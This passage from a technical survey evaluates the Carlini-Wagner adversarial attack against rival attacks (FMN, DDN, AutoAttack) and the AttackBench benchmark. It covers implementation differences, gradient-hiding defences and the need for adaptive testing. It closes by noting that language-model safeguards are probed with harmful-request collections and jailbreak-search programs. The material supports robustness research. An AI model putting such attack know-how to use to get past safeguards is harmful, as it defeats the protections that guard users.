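| MNIST, trained on $L_2$ attacks | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | no figure | 0.79 | 0.94 |
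| CIFAR-10, trained on $L_\infty$ attacks | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, the same with extra data | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on $L_2$ attacks | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On five of the seven networks, CW was within about 12% of the best result. On the MNIST network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks, it needed a change more than three times as large as FMN's. For the network trained for provable robustness, Pintor and colleagues give a running time for CW but no distance, so CW probably failed on at least half of the images. They suspect that such networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images.

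CW did poorly partly because its budget was small. The 2018 DDN paper ran CW for the full nine rounds of 10,000 steps on what seems to be the same public $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network, and CW's median was 2.11, half the 4.22 it got with the small budget. That is still far above FMN's 1.23, so more steps don't fully make up for CW's weaker search.

### AutoAttack

In the 2018 test on that MNIST network, CW needed an average change of 2.08 and DDN 1.84. Taking the smallest change that CW, DDN or DeepFool found for each image lowered the average to 1.69, so the attack with the lowest average didn't find the smallest change for every image.

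AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the rescaled margin loss. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack that stays close to the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients, so it can still work when the gradients are useless.

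The self-adjusting PGD starts with steps twice as long as the distance limit and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first two checks come after steps 22 and 41. If fewer than three quarters of the 19 steps in between raised the loss, the attack halves its step size and returns to the best image so far. It also does this if it hasn't found a better image since the last check and hasn't already shortened its steps. With the margin loss, it beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 37 of the 43 networks.

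Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack's gradient attacks take up to 1,900 steps per image in total, and Square Attack adds up to 5,000 queries. A full CW run takes up to 90,000 steps.

AutoAttack has since taken over much of the role that Carlini and Wagner wanted for their own attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists the accuracy of more than 120 defended models under AutoAttack. The CW attack is not one of AutoAttack's four components, but AutoAttack does use a rescaled version of the CW margin loss.

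### AttackBench

New attacks usually look best in the papers that introduce them, where the designers choose the networks, settings and budgets. With AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by testing 20 attacks under the same conditions. Libraries often write their own versions of an attack, so they tested 102 implementations. Each could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 ordinary steps. AttackBench counts the passes and keeps the closest adversarial example found, even if the implementation would have returned a worse one.

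The score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. For a single network it is

$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and $\epsilon_0$ is the distance at which the combined attacks have fooled it on every image. $A$ is the area under the accuracy-versus-distance curve up to $\epsilon_0$ for the attack being scored, and $A^*$ is the same area for the combined attacks.

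Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the closest known adversarial examples are at distances 1 and 2. Then $\rho$ is 1, $\epsilon_0$ is 2, and $A^*$ is the average distance, 1.5. If another attack finds examples at 1.2 and 2, its area is 1.6 and its score is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. So an attack can score 80% when its changes are only 7% larger on average than the best known ones. An attack scores 100% only if it matches the best known result on every image.

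The table shows scores for the $L_2$ CW attack on the five CIFAR-10 networks, with the Foolbox version of DDN for comparison.

| Network | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 | 98.0 |
| Certified defence | 58.2 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 60.3 | 88.7 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 81.3 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 44.8 | 97.9 |
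| Gradient-hiding defence | 79.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 69.3 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 96.6 |
| Average | 81.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 92.9 |

No version of CW reached the overall top five for $L_2$. Among the 42 implementations that ran on each network, the best CW version ranked between 9th and 22nd, depending on the network. On the undefended network, three of the five CW versions scored within three points of DDN and far ahead of DeepFool, which scored 67. DeepFool's narrow lead over CW in the 2017 tests therefore doesn't seem to hold in general.

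The libraries' versions of the attack differ by up to 50 points on the same network. ART's version calculates the gradients of the two logits separately, so it needs two backward passes per step and completes fewer steps within the budget. TorchAttacks' version stopped after about 200 steps on the undefended network, with most of the budget unused.

Results for other attacks also depend on the implementation. In the $L_1$ tests on CIFAR-10, AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, scored 91% in its original version and 26% in ART's, which restarted five times instead of once and ran out of queries. A paper that reports results for "the CW attack" or "AutoPGD" without naming the implementation and its settings omits information that can matter more than the choice of attack.

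The $L_\infty$ version of CW was among the five worst $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, averaging about 62%, compared with 98% for the best attack. AdvLib's version scored 95% on one adversarially trained network and 0.6% on another.

AttackBench's conditions put CW at a disadvantage. Most implementations run 10,000 steps in each of several rounds, and Cinà and colleagues had to reduce this to fit the budget. A short budget is reasonable for testing efficiency, but it doesn't show how well CW performs when run in full. In the 2018 test, which used full running times, CW and DDN were within a few percent of each other on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

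The testers also had a stake in the ranking. AttackBench's co-authors included Jérôme Rony, who helped design DDN and co-wrote the AdvLib library, and Maura Pintor, who worked on FMN. DDN tied for first on CIFAR-10 in $L_2$, and a newer attack by Cinà and several of the same colleagues won in $L_0$. The testers published their code, and the networks came from other groups, so outsiders can check the results.

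Unlike CW, nearly all the leading attacks set the size of each step independently of the size of the gradient, and most also shorten their steps as they go. Few of them use Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner chose for its speed.

### A fixed test for every defence

Defence designers soon began to treat a failed CW attack as evidence that their defence worked. A 2017 paper on feature squeezing had "Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples" in its title, but it didn't include a test against an adaptive attacker.

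The 2016 paper contributed to this, because Carlini and Wagner recommended their two tests without telling designers to rewrite the loss for each defence. They added that advice in 2017, after breaking the ten detectors, but by then the fixed version of the test was already in use.

AttackBench's gradient-hiding network shows how misleading a fixed test can be. It uses a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, outputs of 5, 2, 1.9 and 0.5 become 5, 2, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises 1.9 to 2.1, they become 5, 0, 2.1 and 0. The network's output jumps in a way that the gradient doesn't reflect. Tramèr and colleagues, who later broke this defence and twelve others, note that its designers intended it to hide gradients.

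Cinà and colleagues report how often each version of CW fooled this network when the change to an image could be any size. Other attacks succeeded on every image, so an adversarial example existed for each image.

| CW version | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Foolbox | 99.3% |
| AdvLib | 94.8% |
| CleverHans | 59.8% |
| TorchAttacks | 51.4% |
| ART | 36.9% |

The network seems to misclassify about 34.5% of the images before any attack, since a program that stopped after a single forward pass had that "success" rate. A designer who ran ART's version with this budget would measure an accuracy of 63%, down from about 65%, and might conclude that the defence had almost stopped the CW attack. Foolbox's version would have brought accuracy below 1%. Longer runs would probably help the weaker versions, but a designer who is pleased with the result has little reason to try them.

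Switching to a better library is not enough to adapt the attack to a defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often took an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and ran it unchanged on their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. The techniques that did break them were already well known, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how designers tested their defences. They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

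Croce and Hein likewise offer AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench lists the best known accuracy for each model next to the AutoAttack figure, so it can record a lower result from an adaptive attack.

### Does stopping the L2 attack stop the other two?

At the end of their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner wrote that a defence that prevents their $L_2$ attack will also prevent their $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, and that designers should therefore establish robustness in $L_2$.

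If the $L_2$ attack finds no adversarial example on the full image, the $L_0$ attack has nothing to start from, because it runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels. The $L_\infty$ attack uses the same margin loss as the $L_2$ attack, so a defence that makes the gradients useless would probably stop both.

Real defences rarely stop the $L_2$ attack outright, however. They make it travel further, and a larger distance in $L_2$ guarantees much less in the other two. If an image has $n$ values between 0 and 1, any change $\delta$ satisfies

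$$\|\delta\|_\infty \geq \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 \geq \|\delta\|_2^2$$

Suppose the nearest adversarial example to a CIFAR-10 image is at an $L_2$ distance of 0.91. The image has 3,072 values, so an $L_\infty$ attacker must change some value by at least $0.91/\sqrt{3072} = 0.016$, or about four brightness levels. An $L_0$ attacker must change at least 0.83 values, which rounds up to one, but any attack has to change at least one value anyway.

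FMN's results allow a test, because Pintor and colleagues attacked the same networks under each distance. The table gives median changes for untargeted attacks.

| Network | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.41 | 0.134 | 7 |
| MNIST, trained on $L_\infty$ attacks | 1.23 | 0.339 | 9 |
| MNIST, trained on $L_2$ attacks | 2.50 | 0.226 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on $L_\infty$ attacks | 0.61 | 0.032 | 8 |
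| CIFAR-10, the same with extra data | 0.69 | 0.040 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on $L_2$ attacks | 0.91 | 0.024 | 14 |

The MNIST results give the claim some support, since training on $L_2$ attacks raised all three distances well above those of the undefended network. The CIFAR-10 results go against it. The network hardest to fool in $L_2$ was the easiest to fool in $L_\infty$, where its median distance of 0.024 is about six brightness levels. Researchers usually allow $L_\infty$ attackers eight levels on CIFAR-10, so the attack would succeed within that limit on more than half of the images.

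Robustness in $L_\infty$ doesn't carry over to $L_2$. Fooling the MNIST network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks took changes two and a half times as large as fooling the undefended network when measured in $L_\infty$, but slightly smaller changes when measured in $L_2$. A designer who claims robustness under a particular distance therefore has to test it under that distance.

### Where the attack turns up now

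In the past two years, the CW attack has mostly served as one test among several. It is still useful for checking detectors, as with *FlowPure* in 2025, because it makes very small changes to inputs. Benchmarks that fix the allowed distance, like the 2026 comparison of transfer attacks, do not include CW in its original form. Researchers who attack models that handle both images and text have tended to choose PGD, as Fox and colleagues did in 2025 and Zhang and colleagues did in 2026. PGD takes little compute, and Pintor and colleagues suggest that it is popular partly because researchers can easily adapt it to a new defence. CW's margin loss is still widely used, including in the score-based attacks that Fu and colleagues set out to block in 2026.

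Defences for language models don't seem to have a test as standard as the CW attack. Researchers share collections of harmful requests, and programs that search for wording that gets past a model's safeguards, but several things that made the CW attack convenient are missing. Text is made of separate units, so an attacker can't change a sentence by a tiny amount and follow the gradient. There is no accepted measure of a small change, and an attacker who wants a forbidden answer usually doesn't need to keep the change small. Success is also harder to define, because someone has to judge whether the answer was really harmful, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. These defences still need to be tested with adaptive attacks, since a safeguard that blocks a fixed list of known attacks may still fail against someone who has studied it.
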